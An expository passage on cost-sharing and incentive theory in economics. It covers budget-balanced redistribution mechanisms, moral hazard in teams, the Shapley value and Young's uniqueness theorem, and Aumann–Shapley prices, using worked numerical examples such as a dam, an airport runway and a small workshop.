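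*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) describes Cavallo's solution, which gives each of the $n$ bidders $1/n$ of the lowest revenue possible given the other bids. The winner faces bids of 6 and 1, so revenue would be at least 1 whatever she bid, and she gets back a third of 1. The middle bidder also gets a third of 1, and the lowest bidder gets a third of 6. The rebates total 2.67, leaving 3.33 undistributed. No bidder can affect her own rebate, so bidding honestly is still her best strategy. With a hundred bidders, at most 2% of the price would be left.

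Shared projects are harder because the decision depends on the total of all the reports. Guo's mechanism never runs a deficit, and it guarantees the members a share of the best possible total benefit that approaches 100% as their number grows. Earlier guarantees for arbitrary valuations approached only 50%. Each member's charge can depend only on the other members' reports, so the mechanism fills in the missing report with a sample from the others. It then estimates the error in the result, the error in that correction, and so on, before adding a surcharge to prevent a deficit.

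Guo's result settles a question open since 2012, but the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log\log n$. For a million members, $\log\log n$ is about 2.6. For three members, the best achievable guarantee is two-thirds. Guo doesn't require that everybody gain from taking part. When honesty, efficient decisions and voluntary participation together make a deficit unavoidable, the mechanism in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) keeps the outside subsidy as small as possible.

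Odahara achieves exact balance by making the payment rule uncertain. The organiser announces two rules before the auction, and an outside event that nobody can influence determines afterwards which one applies.

| Bid | Ordinary payment | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under either rule no money is left over, and each bidder's worst possible payment equals her ordinary one. Bidders who consider only the worst case therefore have the same incentives as before, but it is a strong assumption that bidders think this way. If the middle bidder raised her bid to 8, her rebate under rule A would rise from 3 to 4 and her payment under rule B would stay at zero. She would therefore gain by exaggerating if she thought there was any chance of rule A. Odahara also proves that the repair fails if everyone knows the exact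 probability of each rule, unless the original payments already balanced.

### Effort that nobody can observe

The managers in Groves's model make decisions and send reports, but working is no burden to them. Groves noted that ordinary profit sharing is then also enough if the profits go to head office first, because any positive share makes a manager prefer more company profit to less. If people do find work a burden, the size of the share matters.

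Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Each of $n$ workers chooses an effort $a_i$ at a personal cost of $v_i(a_i)$. Nobody can observe individual efforts, only the output $x$ that they jointly produce. Total surplus, meaning output minus the costs of effort, is largest when each worker's last bit of effort costs as much as it produces:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i}=v_i'(a_i).$$

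A worker whose pay is $s_i(x)$ instead stops where the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to his own pay:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i}=v_i'(a_i).$$

The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(x)=1$, so each worker must receive the full value of an extra unit of output. Efficient effort by all $n$ workers therefore requires total pay to rise by $n$ units for each extra unit of output. But if pay always sums to output, then $\sum_i s_i'(x)=1$, and total pay rises by only one unit.

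Suppose two workers' joint output is the sum of their efforts, and effort $a$ costs a worker $a^2/2$. The marginal cost of effort is then $a$, and its marginal product is 1. Efficient effort is therefore 1 for each worker, but a worker who receives half the output chooses only 0.5.

| | Effort of each | Output | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
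| Efficient effort | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unequal fixed fractions would reduce the surplus further. Equal sharing does much worse in larger teams. Ten such workers would each choose an effort of 0.1 and create a surplus of 0.95, out of a possible 5.

The derivation assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, warns that it is not yet a proof, since a contract could include sudden penalties, but his full proof covers those too. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Any worker could have caused this by saving effort worth about $\varepsilon$. Since nobody knows who did it, the contract has to cut everyone's pay by at least about $\varepsilon$ to deter them all. The total pay of the $n$ workers must then fall by at least about $n\varepsilon$, but they must receive all of the output, which has fallen by only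 $\varepsilon$.

If somebody could measure each worker's output separately, paying each worker the value of his own output would lead to efficient effort, and the payments would add up to exactly the value of the total. Holmström's problem arises because the contract can depend only on total output.

### What the marginality principle leaves unsolved

The marginality principle removes the distortion that scaling causes, but it doesn't by itself produce efficient effort, because it doesn't determine how much of its contribution a unit receives. For example, a flat wage trivially satisfies the principle but gives nobody a financial reason to work.

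Adding full distribution does not solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben split only the gains from working together, which gives them 15 and 5. Each share is the average of that person's two marginal contributions and depends on nothing else. If Ben takes a course that improves his finishing and raises their joint output from 20 to 30, his share rises to 10. He receives only half of the extra 10, so he won't take the course if it costs him 6 a day. If both were paid their full last-unit contributions, with an outsider covering the deficit, the course would raise Ben's pay from 10 to 20 and he would take it. The deficit would also grow from 10 to 20, because Ann's last-unit contribution includes the same improvement.

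### An outsider who breaks the budget

Holmström's own solution was an outsider who takes output away from the team when it underperforms. In Border's version, each of the two workers gets a bonus if output reaches the efficient level of 2, and nothing otherwise. If the bonus is 0.90, a worker who expects the other to put in an effort of 1 earns 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 by doing the same. A worker who puts in less gets no pay, so both work efficiently, and the outsider keeps the remaining 0.20 of output.

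The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) presents this as a reason for people outside the team to own firms. Members who share everything they produce cannot commit to giving it up. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that once they see that output is low, they would all rather cancel the contract and divide what there is. An outsider with a claim to the money will refuse to cancel it.

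But this outsider gains when the team fails. If one worker lowers his effort to 0.9, output is 1.9 and the outsider keeps all of it instead of 0.20. The outsider could pay the worker 1 to do this. After the cost of his effort, the worker would have about 0.60 instead of 0.40, and the outsider would have 0.90. The other worker would put in a full day's effort and be paid nothing. Rasmusen raises the same concern about a manager who profits from low output. An ordinary shareholder has the opposite interest, because his income rises with the firm's output.

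VCG mechanisms are also open to collusion. If the Sales and Design managers each overstated the value of the computer centre by 20, their combined charges would fall from 60 to 25, and head office would have to cover 65 of the cost instead of 20.

Under the bonus contract, neither worker will work if each expects the other to do nothing, because reaching an output of 2 alone would cost 2 in effort. The model also leaves out luck. If a broken machine could reduce output to 1.9, both workers might lose their entire pay despite working hard.

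Holmström's theorem assumes that workers value each extra unit of money equally, and Rasmusen shows that a balanced contract can work when workers are risk averse. If output is too low, a lottery could pick one worker to pay a heavy fine to the other, who also keeps all the output. The payments still sum to output, but a worker who strongly dislikes risk will work hard to avoid the lottery. This requires workers who are either very risk averse or able to pay large fines, and they would all prefer to cancel the lottery before the draw.

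Better information can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that balanced and efficient contracts generally exist if output has enough measurable dimensions, such as quantity and quality. If each worker chooses only a level of effort, two dimensions are enough for any team of three or more, but a team of two needs three dimensions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work from the early 1990s showing that balanced contracts can often bring effort close to the efficient level if the team accepts small departures from that level to make cheating easier to trace.

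### The monitor who keeps the remainder

Ten years before Holmström's article, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed that a monitor should watch the workers. According to *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* (2002), they argued that finding each member's marginal product may cost so much that a firm measures and pays for effort instead. A monitor on a fixed wage would be as tempted to slack as everybody else. Alchian and Demsetz therefore made the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying the others and so gains whenever supervision improves.

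In the two-worker example, a monitor could pay each worker slightly more than 0.50 for an effort of 1 and nothing for less. Output would be 2, and the monitor would keep almost 1, minus the cost of watching. This would create more surplus than equal sharing if watching costs less than 0.25.

The monitor's income also comes out of the team's output, so the shares still add up. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem because pay now depends on observed effort as well as on total output. Holmström's outsider needs to see only the total but gains if the team falls short, whereas the monitor gains if it succeeds. Which arrangement works better depends largely on how hard it is to observe effort. For example, a warehouse crew's effort in loading boxes is easier to observe than a researcher's effort in thinking.

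Observing effort does not reveal who produced what. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* distinguishes cases where marginal products are difficult to measure from cases where synergy between the inputs makes them impossible to measure. A monitor can check that two people carrying a piano upstairs are both lifting, and can pay them for it, but cannot tell by watching how much of the result to attribute to each.

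## The Shapley value, an average over every order of joining

When no outsider will cover a deficit, the units' total pay cannot exceed what they produce together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that divides the total exactly and also satisfies the marginality principle. It pays each unit the average of its marginal contributions over every order in which the units could join.

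Ann and Ben can join their workshop in two orders.

| Order | Ann adds | Ben adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Ben | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben, then Ann | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The members' additions sum to total output, $v(N)$, in every order, so their averages do too, whatever the size of the group. The rule also satisfies marginality, because Ann's share depends only on her own marginal contributions.

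If Ann and Ben split the gains from working together equally, they get the same shares as they do from averaging their marginal contributions over both orders of joining. If Ann gets faster and adds 10 more in either order, her average rises by 10 and Ben still gets 5.

Young explains the rule by imagining a lottery. Participants in a project sign up one at a time in random order, and each pays whatever their arrival adds to the cost. Each participant's Shapley value is the amount they would pay on average. Because the participants can work out these averages in advance, they can agree to pay them without holding the lottery.

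### The formula, applied to the dam

With $n$ units there are $n!$ orders. What unit $i$ adds depends on which units joined before it but not on their sequence, so many orders give the same figure. If the members of coalition $S$ come first, they can line up in $|S|!$ ways, and the units that follow $i$ can line up in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. Hence

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

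In a group of three, a unit's contribution has a weight of 1/3 when it joins first, 1/6 when it joins second after a particular other unit, and 1/3 when it joins last.

The rule divides costs in the same way. In the modified figures for the Tennessee Valley Authority's dam, serving all three purposes costs 515 million dollars.

| Order of joining (thousands of dollars) | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
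|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, flood control, power | 163,520 | 138,087 | 213,393 |
| Navigation, power, flood control | 163,520 | 136,179 | 215,301 |
| Flood control, navigation, power | 160,781 | 140,826 | 213,393 |
| Flood control, power, navigation | 147,630 | 140,826 | 226,544 |
| Power, navigation, flood control | 128,725 | 136,179 | 250,096 |
| Power, flood control, navigation | 147,630 | 117,274 | 250,096 |
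| Average | 151,967.67 | 134,895.17 | 228,137.17 |

These bills are within about 2% of those under the separable costs–remaining benefits method, but navigation and power would together pay slightly more than the cost of a dam built for those two alone. The two methods differ more in how they respond to an overrun. If the full project costs 3 million dollars more, the increase falls on whichever purpose joins last. Each purpose is last in two of the six orders, so each bill rises by 1 million dollars. Power therefore no longer gains from the waste, whereas the other method cut its bill by 169 thousand dollars. Still, a manager who causes the overrun pays only a third of it.

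In southern Sweden, an overrun of 4 million crowns lowered the bill for Kävlinge and Lomma under the separable costs–remaining benefits method. Under the Shapley value, their bill would rise from 6.61 million crowns to about 7.28 million.

### Young's theorem

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved that the Shapley value is the only sharing rule that satisfies full distribution, marginality and symmetry, which requires treating identical units alike. The result also holds with strong monotonicity in place of marginality, because strong monotonicity implies marginality and the Shapley value satisfies both. A unit's Shapley value is an average of its marginal contributions with positive weights, so it cannot fall when none of those contributions falls.

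The three conditions together determine Ben's share. Imagine another workshop in which neither worker can make anything alone, but the two make 10 together. They contribute identically, so symmetry and full distribution give them 5 each. In both workshops, Ben adds nothing when he joins nobody and 10 when he joins Ann, so marginality gives him 5 in the real one too. Full distribution then leaves 15 for Ann.

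### Breaking a situation into elementary games

The general proof needs a systematic way of finding such imaginary workshops. Let $R$ be a set of units. In the elementary game $u_R$, a coalition makes 1 if it includes every member of $R$ and 0 otherwise. Shapley showed that any situation is a weighted sum of elementary games:

$$v=\sum_{R}d(R)\,u_R .$$

We find the weights by starting with single units and working up. The weight $d(R)$ is the worth of $R$ minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For Ann and Ben, the weights are 10 for Ann alone, 0 for Ben alone and 10 for the pair.

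In the lecture tour in New York, Boston and Chicago, no sponsor saves anything alone, so the weight of each pair equals its savings: 120 dollars for New York and Boston, 60 for New York and Chicago, and 90 for Boston and Chicago. These sum to 270, but the full tour saves only 180, so the weight for all three sponsors is −90, which corrects for the overlap between the pairs' savings.

In an elementary game, output appears when the last member of $R$ joins. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value splits the weight equally among them:

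$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{R\ni i}\frac{d(R)}{|R|}.$$

New York's share of the savings is 60 + 30 − 30 = 60 dollars. Boston's is 60 + 45 − 30 = 75, and Chicago's is 30 + 45 − 30 = 45. Their bills are therefore 60, 105 and 375 dollars. If an airline takes 30 dollars off any trip that includes both Boston and Chicago, only the weight for that pair changes, from 90 to 120. Boston and Chicago each pay 15 dollars less, and New York's bill stays at 60. Under the scaled rule, the same discount raised New York's bill by 2.73 dollars.

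Splitting a problem into parts can make the calculation easy even with thousands of units. Young gives figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, when aircraft of eleven types made 13,572 landings. Larger aircraft needed a more expensive runway. A runway for the least demanding type would have cost 65,899 pounds a year. Every landing needed at least that much runway, so an equal split is 4.86 pounds per landing. The next type, the Viscount 800, needed a runway costing 10,826 pounds more. All landings except those of the least demanding type share this extra cost, which brings the Viscount's fee to 5.66 pounds per landing.

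The same method gives a fee of 162.24 pounds for the Boeing 707, which landed only 22 times and was the only aircraft that needed the last extension. If that extension had cost twice as much, the Viscount's fee would still have been 5.66 pounds, because a Viscount adds nothing to the cost of a runway that is already long enough for a Boeing.

### The proof

Any rule that satisfies full distribution, symmetry and marginality agrees with the Shapley value. The proof is by induction on the number of elementary games with non-zero weights.

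1. If there are none, every coalition's worth is zero. All the units are then identical and have nothing to divide, so each gets zero, as it does under the Shapley value.
2. Assume that the rule agrees with the Shapley value whenever there are at most $k$ terms, and consider a situation with $k+1$.
3. Choose a unit $i$ that is missing from at least one of the sets $R$, and delete every term whose set excludes it. Adding $i$ to a coalition never completes a set that excludes $i$, so its marginal contributions stay the same. By marginality, so does its share. At most $k$ terms remain, so this share equals the unit's Shapley value in the shorter sum. The Shapley value also satisfies marginality, so it gives the unit the same share in the original situation.
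4. Any other units belong to every set $R$. A coalition that lacks even one of them makes nothing, so they are interchangeable and symmetry gives them equal shares. Step 3 has already settled everyone else's share, and full distribution determines what is left for them. The Shapley value divides the same remainder equally too, so the two rules agree.

In the furniture workshop, the term for Ann alone does not include Ben. Deleting that term leaves the imaginary workshop that makes 10 only when Ann and Ben are both present.

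The proof compares the real situation with others that may look contrived, and someone might object that a rule only has to work in realistic ones. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, addresses this objection with a different proof, which changes the situation step by step until all the units are identical. In his example, three workers each make nothing alone. Workers 1 and 2 make 3 together, workers 1 and 3 make 1, workers 2 and 3 make 2, and all three make 3.

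To find worker 2's share, suppose the joint output of workers 1 and 3 rises to 2 and the total rises to 4. Worker 2's contributions stay the same, and workers 1 and 2 are now interchangeable. Suppose next that the joint output of workers 1 and 2 falls to 2 and the total falls to 3. Worker 3's contributions stay the same, and all three workers are now identical, so each gets 1. Worker 3 must therefore also get 1 when the total is 4, and workers 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 equally. Worker 2 gets 1.5 there, and so gets 1.5 in the original situation as well.

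Pintér used this method to show that the theorem still holds when restricted to situations where contributions never shrink as the group grows, or to those where adding members never reduces output. Neyman needed even less in *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989), which derives the value from axioms that apply only to combinations of the actual situation and its parts. In *Power Indices Without the Transfer Axiom* (1999), Khmelnitskaya extended the theorem to voting by proving that the same three conditions single out the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one as voters join in random order.

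*An axiomatization of the Shapley mapping using strong monotonicity in interval games* (Ishihara and Shino, 2025) applies the approach to situations where a coalition's worth is a range instead of a single number.

### Shapley's own axioms

Shapley derived the value from different assumptions. In their modern form, he kept full distribution and symmetry but replaced marginality with two other axioms:

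- Null player: a unit that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the units face two problems, each unit's share of the combined problem is the sum of its shares of the separate ones.

Shapley's original symmetry axiom also differed from the usual modern one, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out, but the value is still unique with the modern version.

Additivity makes the proof short. In an elementary game with weight $d(R)$, units outside $R$ add nothing and get nothing, so the members of $R$ share the weight equally. Adding up these shares gives the Shapley value.

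De Clippel and Serrano call it surprising that this leads to an average of marginal contributions, since nothing in the axioms suggests marginality. But Shapley's axioms do imply it. Suppose that Ben's marginal contributions are the same in two situations. The difference between the situations is a situation to which he adds nothing, so he gets zero there by the null player axiom. His shares in the two original situations are then equal by additivity.

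Marginality, full distribution and symmetry also imply the null player axiom. A unit that adds nothing makes the same contributions as it would if nobody could produce anything. In that case everyone would get zero, so by marginality the unit gets zero here too.

The difference matters to anyone who has to justify the rule. Young defends additivity on practical grounds, because it lets accountants allocate operating, maintenance and interest costs separately without their choice of categories affecting the final bills. But it is hard to see why fairness should require additivity. De Clippel and Serrano find marginality more compelling, because a limit on the information that determines somebody's pay is easier to defend than a particular mathematical form. Additivity still follows from Young's theorem, which does not assume it.

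### What each condition rules out

If we drop any one of Young's three conditions, other rules become possible. For each dropped condition, the table shows one such rule applied to the modified dam.

| Rule (thousands of dollars) | Condition it breaks | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | None | 151,968 | 134,895 | 228,137 | 515,000 |
| Banzhaf value | Full distribution | 150,164 | 133,092 | 226,334 | 509,589 |
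| Fixed order: navigation, flood control, power | Symmetry | 163,520 | 138,087 | 213,393 | 515,000 |
| Equal division | Marginality | 171,667 | 171,667 | 171,667 | 515,000 |

The Banzhaf value also averages a unit's marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition the same weight. With three units, each of a unit's four contributions has a weight of one quarter, and the bills add up to 5,411 less than the cost. For Ann and Ben, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, because each worker has only two contributions.

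*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that other averages of marginal contributions generally satisfy neither full distribution nor symmetry, and that symmetry requires the weights to depend only on coalition size. Paying people what they make alone puts all the weight on the empty coalition, and paying last-unit contributions puts it all on the largest one. By Young's theorem, only the Shapley value's weights make the shares add up in every situation.

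Without symmetry, the order of joining can favour some units over others. If navigation always joins first and power last, navigation is charged the full 163,520 for a separate project, while power pays only what it adds to the cost of the other two. A less extreme rule draws the order at random but makes some orders more likely than others. If Ann joins second three times out of four, she gets 17.50 and Ben gets 2.50. Weighted Shapley values work this way. They divide each elementary game in proportion to fixed weights, here 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Such weights could make sense if Ann represented three people.

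*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) cites a theorem by Weber on dropping symmetry from Shapley's axioms. If nobody gets a negative share when extra members never reduce output, the remaining rules are exactly those that average marginal contributions over some random order of joining. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, argued that marginality could replace additivity in this result for three or more units. She withdrew the theorem in a 2009 erratum because one of her own examples contradicted it.

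Suppose that in the furniture workshop Ann gets what she makes alone plus the first 4 of the gains from working together, and Ben gets the rest. With gains of 10, the shares are 14 and 6. Ann adds 10 more when she joins second than when she joins first, so the size of the gains can be worked out from her contributions alone, or from Ben's alone. Each share therefore depends only on that person's own contributions, as marginality requires. But the shares are not additive. If the gains are 3 on each of two days, Ann gets all 6 of the gains if they settle up daily, but only 4 if they settle up once for both days. Khmelnitskaya's example applies a similar rule to the last two units to join a larger group. Besides preventing favouritism, symmetry excludes all such rules.

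Equal division, which failed marginality in the furniture workshop, satisfies the other two conditions and is even additive.

### Later versions of the condition

Economists have since looked for weaker or more natural conditions that lead to the same rule. In *A new axiomatization of the Shapley value* (1989), Youngsub Chun proposed coalitional strategic equivalence, which requires Ben's share to stay the same when the present situation is combined with another to which he contributes nothing. This is marginality in another form, since two situations in which Ben's contributions are the same differ only by one to which he contributes nothing. Chun relaxed symmetry, replacing it with a condition on the ranking of shares, which he called fair ranking, and the requirement that nobody gets anything when there is nothing to divide.

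Casajus (2011), in *Differential marginality, van den Brink fairness, and the Shapley value*, compared units in pairs. If the difference between two units' marginal contributions is the same in two situations, the difference between their shares must be the same too. In the workshop, Ann working alone makes 10 more than Ben working alone, and her share is 10 larger than his. If Ben gets better only at finishing Ann's furniture, so that the pair makes 30, they get 20 and 10, still 10 apart. The scaled rule would give them 18 and 12, reducing the difference from 6.67 to 6.

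Differential marginality lets both shares rise and fall with the total, so equal division satisfies it. *ESENSC* (2026) restates Casajus's result that only the Shapley value satisfies differential marginality, full distribution and the null player axiom together. Differential marginality also follows from symmetry and additivity, so Shapley's axioms already imply it.

Basteck and Huettner obtain the same rule from constrained marginality, which requires a unit's share to stay the same only when its marginal contributions and the total are both unchanged. This is much weaker than marginality, so they need more axioms alongside it: full distribution, symmetry, the null player axiom, and a requirement that a coalition's members do not gain as a group when its worth falls and nothing else changes. The result holds for any number of units except two.

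They also show that, for rules that distribute the whole total, constrained marginality is equivalent to preventing a kind of manipulation. Suppose a company advertises by search, display and email, and the managers of search and email want more credit for sales. The managers reattribute 12 sales from their joint work to email alone, and so also to email combined with display, without changing the total for search and email together. Email's Shapley value rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so the pair gains nothing.

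This protection fails if the two managers credit email on its own with the extra 12 but leave the figure for email and display unchanged, because display then appears to add 12 less to email. Email gains 4, while search and display each lose 2, so the two managers together gain 2 at display's expense.

A recent result weakens Chun's condition further. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, let a unit's share change when its partners become more productive without it, but only by an amount that depends on how much the total rises. Together with full distribution, symmetry and linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity), this leaves every rule of the form

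$$\alpha\,\frac{v(N)}{n}+(1-\alpha)\,\varphi_i(v),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the Shapley value and $\alpha$ can be any number. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, Ann gets 12.50 and Ben 7.50, halfway between the Shapley value and equal division. But the axioms also allow $\alpha=2$, which would give Ann 5 and Ben 15 although Ann contributes more to every coalition. A condition this weak needs a further requirement to exclude such rules.

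### When output depends on how outsiders organise

All these theorems assume that a coalition's worth doesn't depend on what the other units do. De Clippel and Serrano show that without this assumption, the Shapley value isn't the only answer. In one of their examples, any two of three participants can produce a public good. Suppose the participants are the towns Ashby, Barton and Corby, and the good is a flood barrier.

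Ashby and Barton together gain 12 from building a barrier, Ashby and Corby gain 13, Barton and Corby gain 14, and all three gain 24. A town on its own gets nothing if the other two do not cooperate. If Barton and Corby build a barrier without Ashby, Ashby still gets 9 because the barrier protects it too. Barton and Corby each get nothing when the other two towns build without them.

Ashby's worth alone is no longer clear. If we assume that the other two towns would not cooperate, it is 0, and the Shapley value gives the towns 7.50, 8 and 8.50. If we assume that they would, it is 9, and the shares are 10.50, 6.50 and 7. Both rules satisfy full distribution, symmetry and a version of marginality in which a town's share may depend on what its partners lose when it leaves and on where it goes next.

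The conditions don't settle the matter because the windfall of 9 affects every town's contributions. Suppose Barton leaves a partnership with Ashby in which the two gained 12 together. If Barton then stays alone, Ashby is left with 0, so Barton's contribution is 12. If Barton joins Corby instead, Ashby still has 9, so Barton's contribution is only 3. The difference between these two contributions is Ashby's windfall, which can be calculated from Corby's contributions in the same way. A rule can therefore make Barton and Corby pay Ashby an amount that depends on the windfall, and each town's share will still depend only on that town's contributions. The payment doesn't have to be proportional to the windfall, so some of these rules are not additive.

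If each town got 9 when the other two cooperated, any such payments would cancel out. De Clippel and Serrano prove that the three conditions then give a unique answer, again 7.50, 8 and 8.50. The answer is ambiguous only when some units benefit more than others from what outsiders do.

Even then, if a town's share can fall only when at least one of its contributions falls, Ashby must get between 7.50 and 10.50, Barton between 6.50 and 8, and Corby between 7 and 8.50. De Clippel and Serrano interpret such ranges as limits on the taxes or subsidies that could reasonably compensate for the effects of outsiders' decisions.

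A stricter version of marginality restores uniqueness. It measures a town's contribution by assuming that a town that leaves a coalition stays alone, at least at first. Barton's contribution to Ashby is then 12, whatever Ashby would get if Barton joined Corby. The shares of Barton and Corby therefore cannot depend on the windfall. Since the shares must sum to 24, Ashby's cannot depend on it either, and the only possible shares are 7.50, 8 and 8.50. De Clippel and Serrano call this the externality-free value. They treat it as a reference point rather than a complete solution, because it gives Ashby nothing for a real advantage.

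Other assumptions about what happens after a departure lead to other unique rules. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) shows that, once one fixes the weight on each place a departing unit might go, Young's axioms and Shapley's again produce the same value. *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value* describes a related result by Dutta and colleagues, in which the answer depends on how one calculates what the remaining units could do after others are removed from the problem.

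The choice can matter even when people agree on the idea of fairness. Roger Myerson's principle of balanced contributions requires that any two units lose equally from each other's departure. Ben would lose 5 if Ann left, since he makes nothing alone, and Ann would lose 5 if Ben left. De Clippel and Serrano derive the externality-free value from this principle by assuming that a town that leaves stays alone. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) extends the principle differently and derives a value proposed by Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein. With three units, that value gives equal weight to the cases where the other two cooperate and where they do not, so Ashby would get 9 instead of 7.50.

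## Aumann–Shapley prices for inputs that vary by degree

The Shapley value averages over the orders in which whole units, such as Ann and Ben, could join. Hours of labour and tonnes of fuel can be added in any amount, so there is no finite list of orders to average over. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the value to such cases.

Cut every input into a huge number of tiny pieces and let the pieces join in random order. By the time half of all the pieces have joined, almost every order has brought in about half of the labour and half of the fuel, because a large random sample nearly matches the proportions of the whole. A piece that joins at that moment adds the marginal product at half scale. Each piece is equally likely to join at any stage, so its average contribution is the average marginal product as all inputs grow together from zero to their actual quantities $x$:

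$$p_i=\int_0^1 f_i(tx)\,dt.$$

This is the Aumann–Shapley price of input $i$, and the input's share is $x_ip_i$.

The print shop's 5 presses make 40 batches in 8 hours. At a fraction $t$ of full scale, the shop runs for $8t$ hours, so another press would add $8t$ batches. The Aumann–Shapley price of a press is the average of $8t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, which is 4 batches, so the 5 presses account for 20 batches. The price of an hour is 2.5 batches, so the 8 hours account for the other 20.

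### Why the payments add up

Let $h(t)=f(tx)$ be output at a fraction $t$ of full scale. Its rate of change is $h'(t)=\sum_i x_if_i(tx)$, as in the derivation of Euler's theorem. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\sum_i x_ip_i=\int_0^1 h'(t)\,dt=f(x)-f(0).$$

If zero inputs produce zero output, the payments sum to $f(x)$. The proof doesn't depend on returns to scale, so the result also holds for technologies whose returns change with size.

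The firm described earlier has $L$ workers and $K$ machines and produces $100LK/(100+LK)$. With 20 of each it makes 80, but paying each worker and machine its marginal product of 0.8 distributes only 32. If both inputs grow together from zero to 20, a worker's marginal product rises to about 3.2 at 29% of full scale and then falls to 0.8. Its average over that path is 2, which is the worker's Aumann–Shapley price. Machines have the same price, so paying 2 to each of the 40 workers and machines distributes the full 80.

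### When scaling gives the same answer

If $f$ is homogeneous of degree $r$, its marginal products are homogeneous of degree $r-1$, so $f_i(tx)=t^{r-1}f_i(x)$. Then, for positive $r$,

$$p_i=f_i(x)\int_0^1t^{r-1}\,dt=\frac{f_i(x)}{r}.$$

The scaled marginal rule gives the same amount, because by Euler's theorem its payout rate is also $1/r$. In the weaving shed, both rules give the weavers and the looms 50 metres each. Spulber (1986) notes in *Value Allocation with Economies of Scale* that, with constant returns, the Aumann–Shapley allocation is also the competitive one.

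This helps to explain why scaling seems reasonable. Scaling even respects the marginality principle, as long as the technology is homogeneous both before and after a change. Suppose the change leaves labour's marginal product the same at every combination of inputs. How that marginal product grows with scale determines $r$, so $r$ stays the same, and therefore so does labour's share.

### Where the two rules part

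Suppose $x$ days of labour and $y$ days of machine time produce $x+xy$ tonnes. Labour produces one tonne a day unaided, and the machine adds more only if somebody works with it. The workshop uses one day of each and makes 2 tonnes. Then a better hand tool doubles what labour produces unaided, so output becomes $2x+xy$.

| | Output $x+xy$ | Output $2x+xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Marginal product of labour | 2 | 3 |
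| Marginal product of the machine | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled shares: labour, machine | 4/3, 2/3 | 9/4, 3/4 |
| Aumann–Shapley shares: labour, machine | 3/2, 1/2 | 5/2, 1/2 |

The machine's marginal product is $x$ under both technologies, at every combination of inputs. It rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so its average is one half under both. Scaling still gives the machine's owner part of the benefit of the hand tool, because the payout rate rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

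The sum $x+xy$ is not homogeneous, but each of its terms is. The term $x$ has degree 1, so labour's claim to it needs no reduction. The term $xy$ has degree 2, so the two inputs' claims to it must be halved. The Aumann–Shapley price adjusts the claims to each term separately, whereas scaling applies a single correction to the total. This holds for any polynomial production function with no constant term.

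The two rules can differ by much more than this. In the collection that Young edited, Mirman, Tauman and Zang describe a firm with 101 units of each of two materials, which we can call steel and copper. It can make three products:

- one uses a unit of steel and earns 100 dollars;
- one uses half a unit of steel and a unit of copper and earns 200 dollars, but the firm can sell at most 100 of them;
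- one uses a unit of copper and earns 10 dollars.

The best plan earns 25,110 dollars. It makes 100 of the 200-dollar product, so the last unit of copper goes into the 10-dollar one.

| Dollars per unit | Steel | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal profit | 100 | 10 |
| Scaled to fit the total | 226.01 | 22.60 |
| Aumann–Shapley price | 100 | 148.61 |

At any smaller scale along the path, another unit of copper would make one more of the 200-dollar product and take half a unit of steel away from the 100-dollar product, for a net gain of 150 dollars. Scaling leaves this out and values all the copper by the last unit. Mirman, Tauman and Zang add that the marginal figures are still the right ones for deciding how to use resources. A firm that paid 148.61 dollars for a 102nd unit of copper would lose nearly all of that money.

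### Young's theorem on producer incentives

Young warned in 1985 that cost-sharing methods can tempt product managers to alter the production function, and he identified the method that removes the temptation. He required strong monotonicity, applied here to marginal products instead of whole contributions. If $f_i(z)\ge g_i(z)$ at every combination of inputs $z$, then input $i$'s share must be at least as large under $f$ as under $g$. Aumann–Shapley prices satisfy this requirement because they average marginal products, and raising a quantity at every point cannot lower its average. Young proved that no other symmetric method that distributes the whole total satisfies the requirement.

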